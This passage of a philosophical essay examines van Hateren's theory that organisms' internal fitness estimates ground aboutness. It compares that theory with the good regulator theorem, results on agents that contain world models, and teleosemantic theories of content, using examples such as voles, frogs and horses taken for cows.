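*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to a simulated animal searching for food on a flat surface. The animal burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. It moves in a straight line until it detects food, then turns towards the food and eats it if the animal passes close enough. The animal's viability is its expected lifetime.

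The researchers added random errors to the direction in which the animal turned, and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 levels of error. Small errors hardly shortened the animal's expected lifetime, but it fell sharply once the errors passed a threshold.

The threshold comes from geometry. If the animal's reach is half its sensing distance, its heading can be off by up to 30 degrees in either direction and it will still reach the food. That takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information about direction each time it detects food. If its reach is only a tenth of its sensing distance, it needs about 5 bits. The threshold doesn't depend on how fast the animal moves or burns fuel, and it was the same for the other search methods tested.

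An animal with a perfect sensor would live only slightly longer than one at the threshold. Selection for survival would therefore strongly favour accuracy up to the threshold and only weakly beyond it. If x affected survival in a similar way, it could stay quite inaccurate in a well-adapted organism. But the forager uses its sensor to choose a direction, so the model doesn't show whether x would have a threshold, or where it would be.

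According to Bartlett and colleagues, similar thresholds appear in networks of oscillators and in Daisyworld, a model of a planet whose living things affect its temperature. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the framework to engineering.

In a newer application, *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025) suggest that even simple molecules could use information. They model molecules that copy themselves in a vessel with fluid flowing through it. Some types copy themselves faster in strong light and others in weak light. Between periods of growth, the vessel closes and the types gradually convert into one another. If it reopens soon enough, the mixture still reflects the last period's light. When successive periods tend to have similar light, this trace helps the vessel produce more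 molecules.

Piñero and colleagues divide the output into effects of uncertainty, useful information and badly proportioned bets, much like the terms in the growth formula. But the best bets give slower-growing types more than a proportional share at the start, because those types need a head start. Piñero and colleagues propose an experiment with real light-driven replicators. If it works, it will show that a system can benefit from information about its surroundings without estimating its own fitness, so useful information in a cell is not evidence for X.

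### Whether a good regulator must be a model

A different kind of argument starts from a theorem about control, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this claim were true in a strong sense, any organism that kept itself alive would need an internal model of whatever threatened it.

The theorem is much weaker. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible, and is as simple as any that does so, must be a homomorphic image of the system it regulates, which roughly means that it behaves like a simplified version of that system. For example, a heater that runs high on cold days, low on mild days and not at all on hot days has one setting for each kind of weather. A heater that chose at random between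 two identical burners would keep the house just as warm, but the weather would no longer determine which burner it used. The theorem doesn't cover this second heater, because its randomness makes it needlessly complex.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby showed only that some good regulators are models. Conant and Ashby's theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in the real world. Outcomes can also be predictable without being good, as in a house that is always at 40°C.

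Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem with a different notion of a model. An observer chooses which combined states of an agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there are starting states from which the pair never leaves the good states. The observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which states of the environment are possible, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent senses more. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

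Such a model can be trivial. If we count a stone as doing well while it stays intact, and no weather can break it, we can credit it with a belief that rules out no weather. The theorem accommodates simple robots that perform tasks without any apparent model in the same way. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer supplies both the standard of success and the interpretation, though the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. Van Hateren's account needs an x that estimates fitness whether or not anyone interprets it, so the theorem doesn't provide what it needs.

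### Capable agents and world models

We can conclude more about what an agent has learned when its tasks are more demanding. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that keeps performing well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can reach many different goals. In that result, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

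The proof extracts these estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how likely an agent thinks it is that pressing a button will open a door. We can offer it a choice between two goals, such as having the door open on more than 30 of 50 presses or on at most 30. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing the number 30 and seeing where the agent's choice switches, we can work out the probability it is acting on.

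If the true probability is P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. The agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For an event with a true probability of 50%, a perfect agent that handles goals of up to 51 steps has an error of at most 10 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only half as often has the same error limit if it handles goals of up to 101 steps.

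The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent sees its full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent predicts rare events well. For an event with a 0.1% chance, the limit on error for the perfect agent with 51-step goals is about 0.6 percentage points, six times the event's probability, so the agent could treat a rare disaster as impossible.

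Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices may imply nothing about these probabilities, even if it chooses perfectly. A bacterium that responds only to its present conditions could therefore do well without a world model. The theorem doesn't show that an agent needs to estimate its own fitness, because it concerns how actions affect the environment, and an agent could predict those effects without registering what they mean for its survival.

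In van Hateren's simulations of planning, organisms receive correct estimates of the fitness that untried actions would bring. An animal that could reliably reach many distant goals would already have much of the information needed to predict what such actions would do. But to estimate the resulting fitness, it would still have to judge how each outcome would affect its chances of surviving and reproducing.

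## How the match between estimate and fitness becomes aboutness

The first three steps of the argument, if right, show only that the estimate, x, roughly matches the organism's fitness, f. Two trees can match in height without either being about the other. Also, if x matches f, then f matches x, but x can be about f without f being about x.

### Why the relation runs one way

Van Hateren's answer is that the match between x and f gives x an effect it would otherwise lack. Through ordinary chemistry, x changes R, the rate of random change, whether or not it resembles f, but it raises the organism's later fitness only if it resembles f. In the earlier example of an animal with two ways of living, average fitness was 1.00 with an x unrelated to f and 1.41 with a perfectly accurate one.

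The match between x and f gives f no comparable new kind of effect, though it may raise f's value later on. A fitness of 1.5 means the same prospects of surviving and reproducing whether or not the animal contains an estimator. Van Hateren concludes that x points to f but f does not point to x, because only the first relation makes a difference to the organism that contains and uses x.

This explains how a relation could run one way without anyone to interpret it, but it is less clear that the relation amounts to aboutness. A moth's wings may resemble the bark it rests on, yet few people would say that the wings are about the bark. Selection maintains this match too, and the match also runs one way. The resemblance hides the moth from birds, which gives the wing pattern an effect it would otherwise lack, while the bark gains nothing.

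A defender could answer that other processes inside the organism respond to x, and that how well their response turns out depends on f. The moth's wing pattern doesn't guide any process in the moth, since it acts on the eyes of birds. This seems a reasonable addition, but it brings the account closer to teleosemantics, where a state's content can depend on the mechanism that uses it. Van Hateren also claims only a minimal form of aboutness at this stage, one that doesn't require a mind and falls well short of human thought.

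There is also some doubt about which quantity x is about. The extra effect of x comes from matching whatever quantity it must match for random changes to be beneficial. As the case of crowding showed, that quantity is sometimes the likely benefit of changing rather than f. By van Hateren's own reasoning, x would then be about that benefit.

### Accuracy as a cause

In 2021 van Hateren argued further that C, the accuracy of x, is itself a cause of later fitness. The argument uses the interventionist account of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first slightly tends to change the second. An experimenter could raise C by giving X a better sensor, or lower it by moving the organism to a place where its rules of thumb fail. The organism's later fitness would then gradually rise or fall with C.

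C also counts as a cause if we ask what would have happened without it, because an x unrelated to f would have brought no gain. C is harder to reconcile with theories that require a cause to transfer something, such as energy, to its effect. Van Hateren suggests that C might transfer something statistical, such as information, but leaves the question open.

Van Hateren adds that X and F can both change without changing C, and that later fitness then stays the same. This is too strong as stated, because a lasting drought lowers later fitness even if x follows it perfectly. The claim can hold only for the part of later fitness that the estimate-driven loop contributes.

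C is also a summary, and different sets of errors can give the same C. Suppose that in half of the conditions our animal meets, the choice between its two ways of living matters a great deal, with f at 1.8 or 0.2. In the other half it matters little, with f at 1.2 or 0.8. If x is always right when the stakes are high and right half the time when they are low, it is right in 75% of conditions and average f is 1.33. If x is instead always right when the stakes are low and right half the time when they are high, it is still right in 75% of conditions, but average f is only 1.08. A measure of C that gave more weight to costly errors would distinguish these two cases. Still, the example suggests that particular successes and errors have the causal effects, and that C is a convenient way to add them up.

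### Whether accuracy is something over and above its parts

Van Hateren calls C a strongly emergent cause. Emergence is the appearance of something new when parts interact. Kesić (2026), in *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology*, describes a fluid heated from below, whose disorderly movement becomes coordinated once the temperature difference is large enough. This would usually count as weak emergence, because a detailed enough simulation of the parts would reproduce the pattern. In strong emergence, the new thing has causal powers that do not follow from the parts and their surroundings, even in principle.

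A sceptic might object that C cannot cause anything because it only describes how well two quantities agree. Van Hateren accepts that such an agreement normally has no effect, but argues that C acquires one once x controls random change. C can be both a description and a cause because the two roles operate at different speeds. X produces x quickly, while the benefit of a good match builds up slowly. This answer is fair but limited. The fit between a key and a lock is also a relation, and it helps explain why the door opens, but nobody concludes that the fit is an extra ingredient alongside the shapes of the metal parts.

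Another objection is that estimating is something people do, so calling x an estimate presupposes an observer. Van Hateren replies that an organism needs no statistical knowledge to contain an estimator, just as animals can see colours without knowing about electromagnetism. He borrows a scheme from Charles Peirce, a philosopher who studied signs. For Peirce, a sign refers to its object through an interpretation, as smoke refers to fire through the idea that smoke usually means fire. Van Hateren tentatively treats x as the sign, f as its object, and the estimate-driven loop as the interpretation. No observer has to read x, because its value already affects how much the organism changes.

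The match benefits the organism whether or not anyone observes it. But "estimate" means more than "match", because an estimate is *of* something and can be wrong about it. If this extra meaning doesn't come from an observer, it has to come from selection, and the moth's wings suggest that selection for a match is not enough. The rest has to come from how the organism uses x.

The hardest objection is that C has no causal role if physical events such as sensing, mutation, birth and death already account for an organism's later fitness. Van Hateren replies that C can't be reduced to X alone, because it also depends on f, and therefore on the world outside. He argues that it can't be reduced to the organism and its surroundings together either, because the random changes have no definite outcome until they happen, and each outcome affects the changes that follow. If we rebuilt the same organism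 in the same surroundings, its history would turn out differently. Recording the random changes and replaying them wouldn't count, because they would no longer be random. Van Hateren concludes that C is best regarded as a non-material cause, though it could still count as physical in a broad sense.

This shows that nobody could work out an organism's exact history in advance, but the *tendency* of accurate estimates to raise fitness may still be derivable. In roulette with 37 pockets, a bet on red wins in 18 of them, so the casino keeps on average 1/37 of each stake, or about 2.7%. Suppose a gambler doubles the stake after every loss. The size of each bet then depends on earlier chance results and affects how large the next gain or loss will be, much as x affects the size of later random changes. No one can predict the gambler's results that evening, but the wheel and the rules still fix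 the average loss at 2.7% of everything staked.

Van Hateren agrees that randomness alone does not usually produce strong emergence, but says the loop is special because it keeps mixing chance with deterministic processes. However, the gambler also keeps mixing the two. In the 2015 model, the advantage of an accurate estimate x follows from the rules for fitness, reproduction and step size, without a separate term for C.

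The noise also probably doesn't have to be truly undetermined. Computer programs normally get their random numbers from deterministic formulas, and a simulated organism that used such numbers could still benefit from an accurate x. Van Hateren mentions the physicist Michael Berry's argument that the unknown position of one electron at the edge of the visible universe makes molecular motion incalculable within a tiny fraction of a second. This illustrates unpredictability, but a fully determined process can also be unpredictable.

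### Aboutness without strong emergence

Aboutness does not seem to need strong emergence. The one-way argument requires that the match between x and f affects later fitness, and it works equally well if that effect follows from the parts.

Rodríguez Higuera similarly remarked, in a 2016 footnote in the journal *Biosemiotics*, that van Hateren's argument seemed to require only weak emergence. Van Hateren replied in *A Clear and Understood Case of Strong Emergence* (2017) that the process produces new causal powers that are not equivalent to the combined powers of its parts. There seems to be little other independent criticism of the claim of strong emergence.

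In the 2015 paper, van Hateren argued partly from the difficulty of modelling the loop, since fitness is too complex to describe exactly and mathematics can handle chance only indirectly, through probabilities. These are limits on what people can calculate, so they support Rodríguez Higuera's reading. The 2021 argument is meant to avoid this weakness by locating the irreducibility in the randomness itself, but the difference between an exact history and a tendency is a problem for it.

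A more modest position might be that aboutness is real in the sense that Philip Ball defends for agency, the capacity of organisms to act towards goals. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, he answers the critics DiFrisco and Gawne by arguing that agency is a real property of organisms even though it arises from molecular, physiological and evolutionary mechanisms. He compares it to the melting of ice, which is real even though it comes down to what water molecules do.

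The stronger claim also poses a problem for naturalists. *Neurobiological emergentism* argues that strong emergence, as an account of consciousness, would inevitably lead to a form of mind-body dualism. It is arguing against the idea that consciousness requires new fundamental physics, which van Hateren does not propose. But van Hateren allows that C might be seen as letting "some sort of dualism" emerge from a purely physical world. Anyone who dislikes that can drop strong emergence and keep the rest of the theory.

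### Taking the estimate apart

Even if x is about f, this explains only how a state can be about the organism's own fitness, not how a fear of snakes can be about snakes. Nor can x as a whole be about something that does not exist, since a living organism always has some fitness. Van Hateren uses the components of X to explain more specific aboutness.

One reason to expect such components is that the causes of fitness tend to change in groups. When food runs short, an animal has less energy, its rivals become more aggressive, and it has to spend more time searching in the open. If X has a component for food, one adjustment to that component can update x for all these changes. Without it, many separate parts of X would have to change together by chance. Organisms whose X is divided roughly as F is should therefore improve their estimates more easily, through either evolution or learning, though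 no simulation has tested this.

But a good estimate does not always need components. A bacterium that monitored only its own growth might have an x that followed f fairly well, with no components for food or danger. Components become useful when a general sign of success comes too late to act on. An animal that detects predators only through its injuries has little time left to change its behaviour.

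X determines how F is divided into components, because F has no labelled parts of its own. One species might have a single component for all predators, while another separates hawks from foxes because it escapes from them differently. These divisions are constrained, because some causes of fitness really do vary together. A component also doesn't have to copy its target in detail. For example, a meteorologist may use a chart to judge how a hurricane will develop, while a farmer may use a rule of thumb about the sky.

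In van Hateren's account, the components of x inherit their aboutness from x, and the one-way argument applies to them too. A component that registers foxes affects an animal's later fitness only by contributing to x, but a fox can lower the animal's fitness whether or not any component registers it. So the component is about the fox, not the other way around.

### One animal's sense of danger

Van Hateren uses danger as an example of a component that combines simpler ones. A hypothetical vole's danger component draws on the scent of foxes, sudden shadows and rustling in the grass. When the component rises, x falls. The vole's real fitness is 1.2 when it is safe and 0.7 when a threat is near.

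| Situation | f | x |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, and the vole detects none | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A fox is near, and the vole detects it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A disease is spreading, and nothing in X registers it | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| A fox is near, but danger has too little influence on x | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| A harmless hum raises the danger component | 1.2 | 0.7 |

When the vole detects the fox, the component's estimate is correct even if the fox leaves without attacking, because the vole's prospects did get worse for a while.

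The disease is a missed factor. It lowers f, but no part of the vole's X stands for it, so x is too high. This is closer to ignorance than to a false belief, because the danger component has not misrepresented anything it registers. X may lack a part for the disease because the vole's ancestors never met it, or because the equipment to detect it would lower fitness more than detection would raise it.

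An inaccurate estimate can arise in two ways. The component may register the threat incorrectly, for example by responding to a distant fox as if it were close. Or it may register the threat correctly but have the wrong influence on x, as in the table. In that case, the vole detects the fox but underestimates how much foxes harm its prospects.

The hum is a false factor. Perhaps the vole once escaped from a fox near a power line, and its danger component has responded to humming ever since. Van Hateren says that such a factor still refers to fitness, because it belongs to an estimate of fitness, but to a wrong or non-existent part of it. The theory therefore allows for states about things that do not exist, such as the vole's state, which would suit a world in which something dangerous hums.

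An organism can also fail to recognise that two of its components have the same target. Suppose the vole has one component for the shape of a fox and another for its scent, each of which lowers x by 0.5. When one fox is both visible and upwind, x falls to 0.2, although f is 0.7, because the vole has counted the fox as two threats. People can likewise think about the morning star and the evening star without knowing that both are Venus. In van Hateren's account, the two components have different meanings because they play different roles in X, and an X that connected them would usually give a better x.

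### Whether inheritance fixes what a component refers to

In the table, the hum lowers x from 1.2 to 0.7. We could say that the vole's component is about a humming predator that does not exist. It could also be about the real hum and exaggerate its importance, or be about danger in general and have been triggered by mistake. The value of x, the random changes and later fitness are the same under all three descriptions. Inheritance from x shows that the component contributes to an estimate of fitness, but not which description is correct.

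If a component works well most of the time, we can narrow down what it is about by asking what it would have to follow for x to match f across many circumstances. If the vole's danger component followed rustling, x would be wrong on every windy day. The match would be better if the component followed predators, which is a good reason to say that it is about predators and uses rustling as a clue. The test is less decisive between predators and, say, "animals likely to eat me", because these affect fitness in the same way. It doesn't work for the hum, because a component for humming predators would not improve x by following anything.

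Van Hateren distinguishes a component's actual target from the target that X assumes it has. A power line triggers the vole's component, but X assumes a predator. This describes error well, but assuming that something is a predator is already a case of aboutness, so the original question returns. To avoid circularity, van Hateren has to explain the assumption by the component's role in X, meaning what raises it, how it combines with other components and how it affects x. Roles can differ without anyone to interpret them, but it remains unclear whether a role alone can determine that a component is about foxes, particularly if X is also wrong about how foxes affect fitness.

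Inheritance may also assign aboutness too widely. Van Hateren counts a component as directed at something even if it makes x worse, provided that it contributes to X. He allows that some irrelevant factors could be mostly random and generated by the organism itself. A random flicker in a nerve cell that feeds into x would then refer to a non-existent factor, though it seems more natural to call it noise. The theory needs a way to distinguish a component with a false target from a disturbance with no target. One option is to require that the component, or the process that produced it, usually improves the estimate. That would exclude the flicker and keep the hum, because voles also learn about real threats through the same process. But it would make a component's content depend on how it arose, and van Hateren holds that only the organism's present form and circumstances matter.

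### From private components to shared symbols

A single vole has few ways to check whether humming is dangerous, but animals that warn one another can do better. An alarm call helps only if the caller and the listener have roughly the same sense of danger, so van Hateren expects their danger components to become more alike where both benefit from the warning. The animals may also drop irrelevant clues, such as the hum, because a call that is often followed by no danger is of little use to the others.

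Some evidence supports the first part. Van Hateren cites Luc Steels's finding that robots that communicate about coloured samples can settle on a stable, shared set of symbols. These robots did not estimate their own fitness, which suggests that communication can align symbols even without the kind of aboutness van Hateren describes. Alignment also does not guarantee accuracy, because animals that all mistakenly fear the hum will confirm one another's error with their calls.

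With communication, a component in one animal can also be about a component in another. An animal that hears an alarm, for example, may benefit from estimating what the caller has detected, or whether the caller is trying to deceive it. It cannot observe the caller's components directly, so it has to infer them from behaviour. This takes a lot of processing, and van Hateren expects it to evolve only where the behaviour of others matters greatly to fitness.

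Human language extends aboutness because thousands or millions of people share its symbols. In van Hateren's account, someone who uses the word "tree" has a component that is about a particular tree and also about how the community uses the word. Shared usage makes errors more clear-cut. A person who calls a hoverfly a wasp has said something false, because the community has settled what "wasp" means, whereas an animal that confuses the two has an inaccurate estimate. Public knowledge also lets people think about unicorns while knowing that none exist.

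Van Hateren explains reference to abstract objects with the public version of a component, which is spread over many people, some of them dead, and is not a concrete thing in any one place. A thought about the number π would be about only such a public version. But π seems to have definite digits that nobody has worked out, and people's present usage does not contain them. Van Hateren could say that the community shares a method for calculating π, and that the method determines the digits. The theory would then have to explain how a component comes to be about all the method's results, including those nobody has calculated.

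### A wider notion of fitness

Much of what people talk and think about has little to do with their own survival and reproduction, so van Hateren widens the idea of fitness. Inclusive fitness, a standard concept in biology, counts the help an organism gives to its relatives, because they carry many of the same genes. Van Hateren's own extension, *extensive fitness*, also counts help to individuals who are similar in form or behaviour, whether or not they are related.

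Van Hateren tested this with an extended version of the 2015 model, in which an organism's observable type is the sum of its heredity, h, and its behaviour, b. Organisms help those with the same h in some populations and those with the same h + b in others. In both cases, an organism's fitness increases with the size of its group, but by less with each added member. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies fitness by the same factor.

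Populations that helped organisms of the same observable type beat populations that helped relatives in all 100 simulations, typically in about 40 generations. Helping by observable type often benefits organisms with different heredity, while helping relatives may benefit organisms poorly adapted to present conditions. In the model these two drawbacks cancel exactly, so group size decides the outcome. Behaviour adapts much faster than heredity, so more organisms share an observable type that suits the environment than share any particular h, and their larger groups bring a larger benefit. In further competitions, populations that combined both kinds of help in roughly equal measure did best.

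The result depends on the assumptions that larger groups always help their members more and that organisms receive, on average, as much help as they give. Van Hateren notes that the model leaves out impostors and freeloaders, who would weaken the advantage, and that organisms need considerable intelligence to recognise others with similar behaviour. If extensive fitness exists, it is therefore probably fully developed only in humans.

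People can easily change how they behave, so the members of a group of similar people might soon become less alike. Language would help by letting them change together. On this view, language evolved partly because it stabilised groups whose members helped one another, and x came to estimate a fitness that includes the success of such groups. This is much more speculative than the argument about x and f in a single organism. The simulations contain no language and no components, and they compare ways of helping, not ways of referring.

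Widening fitness also makes the theory harder to test. If a person's fitness includes the spread of their ideas and the success of people like them, then almost anything people care about could count as part of it, and it is hard to name an x that clearly no longer matches f. The selection argument also needs reworking, because it relies on organisms with poor estimates leaving fewer descendants. An idea can spread quickly even if the people who adopt it have fewer children, so a good estimate of how well an idea will spread may be a poor estimate of how many descendants its holders will leave.

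## How the account compares with other theories of content

On van Hateren's account, a component of X is about something because it helps to estimate fitness, but this does not always determine what the component is about. Other philosophers have worked on that problem since the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) separates two questions that a theory of content must answer: why a state has any content at all, and why it has one particular content. Van Hateren's main idea addresses the first question, while his rivals have concentrated on the second.

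### Content as information

On the simplest tracking theory, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare ideas of representation in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, and report that this broad idea is fairly common in machine learning. One advantage is that researchers don't need to know anything about an animal's ancestors to measure whether a nerve cell's activity depends on what the animal sees.

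But information alone can't explain how a state can be wrong or why it has a single content. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the left for things on the right. As Baker and colleagues point out, this person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so if information were all that mattered, they would misrepresent nothing. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and they carry information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture. Information also can't explain why aboutness runs in only one direction, because causes carry information about their effects too.

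Fred Dretske's version was stricter: a signal indicates food only if the probability of food given the signal is one under suitable background conditions. A signal that is right 99 times in 100 therefore doesn't indicate food, and no signal can indicate food when there is none. Dretske later allowed for error by defining a representation as a state with the *function* of indicating something, since a state can fail to perform its function.

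Dretske saw that this still left content unsettled. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them along the Earth's magnetic field, down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward instead, where they die. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented where oxygen is low if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found low oxygen by following the field. Dretske suggested that content becomes definite only in animals that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because no fixed list of clues could then be the content instead of the thing itself. But this seems to imply that innate perception has no definite content.

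Jerry Fodor tried to explain how a thought can be mistaken without appealing to functions or history. A horse on a dark night may cause someone to think "cow". Fodor argued that horses can cause this thought only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but cows would still cause it even if horses never did. On his account, this asymmetry makes the thought about cows. Critics ask why one causal link should depend on the other. If the reason is that people use the thought to think about cows, the explanation is circular.

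### Content from selection

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from how organisms use a state. A *producer* sends a signal and a *consumer* responds to it. The signal's content is the condition that explains how such responses helped in the past cases that led selection to preserve the consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, likewise argues that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear an alarm call determines what the call means.

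These signals don't have to be reliable. If diving lowers a beaver's fitness by one unit, and ignoring a predator lowers it by 100, diving is better on average whenever more than 1% of splashes coincide with real danger. Selection could then preserve a splash that is a false alarm 98% of the time. The splash would still mean danger, because diving helps only when the danger is real. It couldn't have that meaning under Dretske's strict notion of information.

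Karen Neander objected that Millikan's theory makes content too specific. Catching an insect helped a frog's ancestors only if the insect carried no disease and no crow was waiting nearby, so the frog's signal might have to mean "healthy food with no crow about". Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about disease or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of signalling their absence.

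In Neander's own theory, the content of a sensory state depends on the system that produces it. The state represents whatever selection favoured that system for responding to, and selection can only favour a sensitivity that the system has. A frog's eyes react to size, darkness and motion, but not to nourishment. Neander argued that this fits the science of vision, which explains how the brain first represents the surface features of objects. The experiments in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* support this explanation. When black shapes circled a common toad, how often it turned towards them depended on the shapes' dimensions and proportions, although none of them was food.

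A producer-based theory must also explain why we see a chair rather than the light it reflects, since our eyes respond to both. Neander answered that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the chair, not the reverse. Peter Schulte has since extended the theory by appealing to perceptual constancy, such as our ability to see paper as white in both sunlight and lamplight. The problem is still open, and a forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar, listed on PhilArchive, challenges Schulte's version with evidence from colour constancy and the chemistry of colour.

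Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory does not require separate producers and consumers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has three main conditions. The system must bring about some outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in varied circumstances. The outcome must have been good for the system in a way that helps explain why the system still produces it. And the system's internal parts must achieve the outcome by correlating with features of the world or by mirroring its structure, as a map does. The benefit can work through natural selection, learning or the individual's own survival, so the relevant history can fit within one lifetime. Some critics think these conditions are too easy to meet. For example, a plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light barely meets the robustness condition.

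All three theories need only processes that biologists already know about, whereas van Hateren's also needs X, which affects only how much an organism varies. This difference matters even for the simplest example in the debate.

### The frog

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet thrown by an experimenter. The theories differ on whether the frog's visual signal is wrong when it snaps at a pellet.

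| Theory | What the signal is about | Is it wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone | Everything it depends on | No |
| Dretske | Nothing definite, unless the frog can learn new clues | Not settled |
| Fodor | Small, dark, moving things | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving things | No |
| Shea | Probably food | Probably |
| Van Hateren | Food, if the signal feeds into X | Yes, if the signal feeds into X |

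Fodor's theory favours dark specks because the frog would still snap at them if they weren't flies, but would ignore flies that didn't look like dark specks. Millikan's favours food because only food explains how snapping kept the frog's ancestors alive, and Shea's probably does too, for a similar reason. Neander's theory does allow for some errors, such as when a frog with certain kinds of brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which its visual system should not respond to in that way.

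For van Hateren, what the frog's signal is about depends on how the signal is used. If it only guided the tongue, it would be part of ordinary control and would not be about anything. If it also feeds into X, an inedible pellet raises the frog's fitness estimate x without improving its prospects. The estimate would be more accurate if the signal followed food instead of dark specks, so food is the better candidate for the signal's content. Similarly, van Hateren holds that if a part helps the organism but X doesn't monitor it, the part has a function only in an observer's description.

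Like Millikan's theory, this account bases a signal's content on what follows from the signal, not on what triggers it. But it seems odd that a signal that has guided a frog to thousands of flies might be about nothing. Under this account, nobody can tell whether the signal has content until someone finds X, whereas Neander's theory can be applied to a toad's nerve cells today.

### The horse taken for a cow

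Suppose a horse on a dark night causes someone to think "cow". If content is just information, the thought is about cows or poorly lit horses, so it is correct. Dretske first proposed that a thought's content depends on what causes it while a person is learning to use it. Fodor replied that no clear moment separates learning from later use, and that a horse on a dark night would have caused the same thought during learning. On Fodor's own theory, as we saw, the thought is about cows, so it is mistaken.

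Millikan's theory also implies that the thought is about cows, because people act on it in ways that succeed only if the animal is a cow, such as going out to milk it. On Shea's theory, learning from these successes and failures would tie the thought to cows. Neander's theory covers only sensory states, so it can't settle what a concept such as "cow" is about. The visual system may correctly represent a large, four-legged shape, and the mistake may occur in a later judgement.

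Van Hateren holds that the internal fitness estimate, X, has separate components for horses and cows, which stay separate even when the light is too poor to tell the animals apart. One mistake is no reason to change what either component is about. A change would make sense only if people consistently confused the two animals in many conditions over a long time, and most of their community did too.

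This explains why the components keep their contents, but not why one of them is about cows to begin with. Its role in X offers an answer. A farmer's cow component might lead them to expect milk. If it followed "cows, or horses at night", the farmer would expect milk from some horses, and x would be less accurate than if the component followed only cows. Like Fodor, van Hateren relies on what would happen in other circumstances, but the estimator account gives a reason to consider them, because an estimate is more useful if it works in daylight too.

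The account differs more sharply from teleosemantics when a whole community can't tell two things apart. Philosophers often imagine a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up. Van Hateren holds that the difference is irrelevant to what "water" means if neither X nor the language community can detect it. Most teleosemanticists think the content of a thought can depend on the thinker's past surroundings, so two people with identical brains could be thinking about different liquids.

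### Properties that always go together

In his best-known objection to teleosemantics, Fodor imagines a frog in a pond where every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. Snapping at flies and snapping at dark specks have exactly the same effect on the frog's survival. We can say that selection favoured fly detection or that it favoured speck detection, and counting births and deaths won't show which is right. If content depends on which description we choose, the theory hasn't explained it as a natural fact about the frog. Appealing to information alone doesn't settle the question, because the frog's signal carries the same information about both.

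Millikan and Neander reply that selection depends on what causes what, not just on what occurs together. Neander takes the frog's signal to be about something dark and moving, because darkness and motion affected the frog's eyes, while Millikan takes it to be about food, because nourishment kept the frog alive. Both answers are definite, but they differ because these properties contributed at different stages.

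A related problem remains even if the properties don't always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes antelopes in which selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let the antelopes move to higher ground, where they found better pasture, grew healthier and had more young. Selection favoured the new form for all these effects, so its history doesn't determine which of them is its function.

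Some philosophers therefore combine the candidates or accept some vagueness. Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving food". Manolo Martínez suggested that it is about flies, because flies are a natural kind, which explains why these properties occur together. Karl Bergman argues that the signal's content is only mildly indeterminate, and that human beliefs need not have the same problem.

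Van Hateren replies that Fodor's objection applies to the fitness process F but not to X, the organism's internal estimate of its fitness. X has to be accurate in as many circumstances as possible, including some that have never occurred. If there is any indication that two things differ, X should represent them separately, because they may affect fitness differently in future. Van Hateren expects organisms whose X does this to outcompete the rest.

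Because fitness depends on the future, events that have never happened can help determine what a component is about. Suppose flies and dark specks have always coincided, but there is now a 1% chance that the wind will fill the pond with dark seeds. The frog's present fitness already reflects that chance, which its ancestors' history can't. A component that tracked food would therefore give a better estimate than one that tracked specks, even before any seeds arrived. However, Millikan's theory also identifies food as the content, without relying on the seeds.

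Van Hateren's reply is weaker for a frog whose X doesn't register the difference between flies and specks. The fact that X *should* distinguish them doesn't determine what its single component is about now. The reply also has trouble with properties that necessarily occur together. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so no future circumstance could favour one property over the other. X might count sides by one process and angles by another, which would explain how we can have a different thought about each. But that explanation would rely on the internal roles of the components, not on future fitness.

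### Swampman
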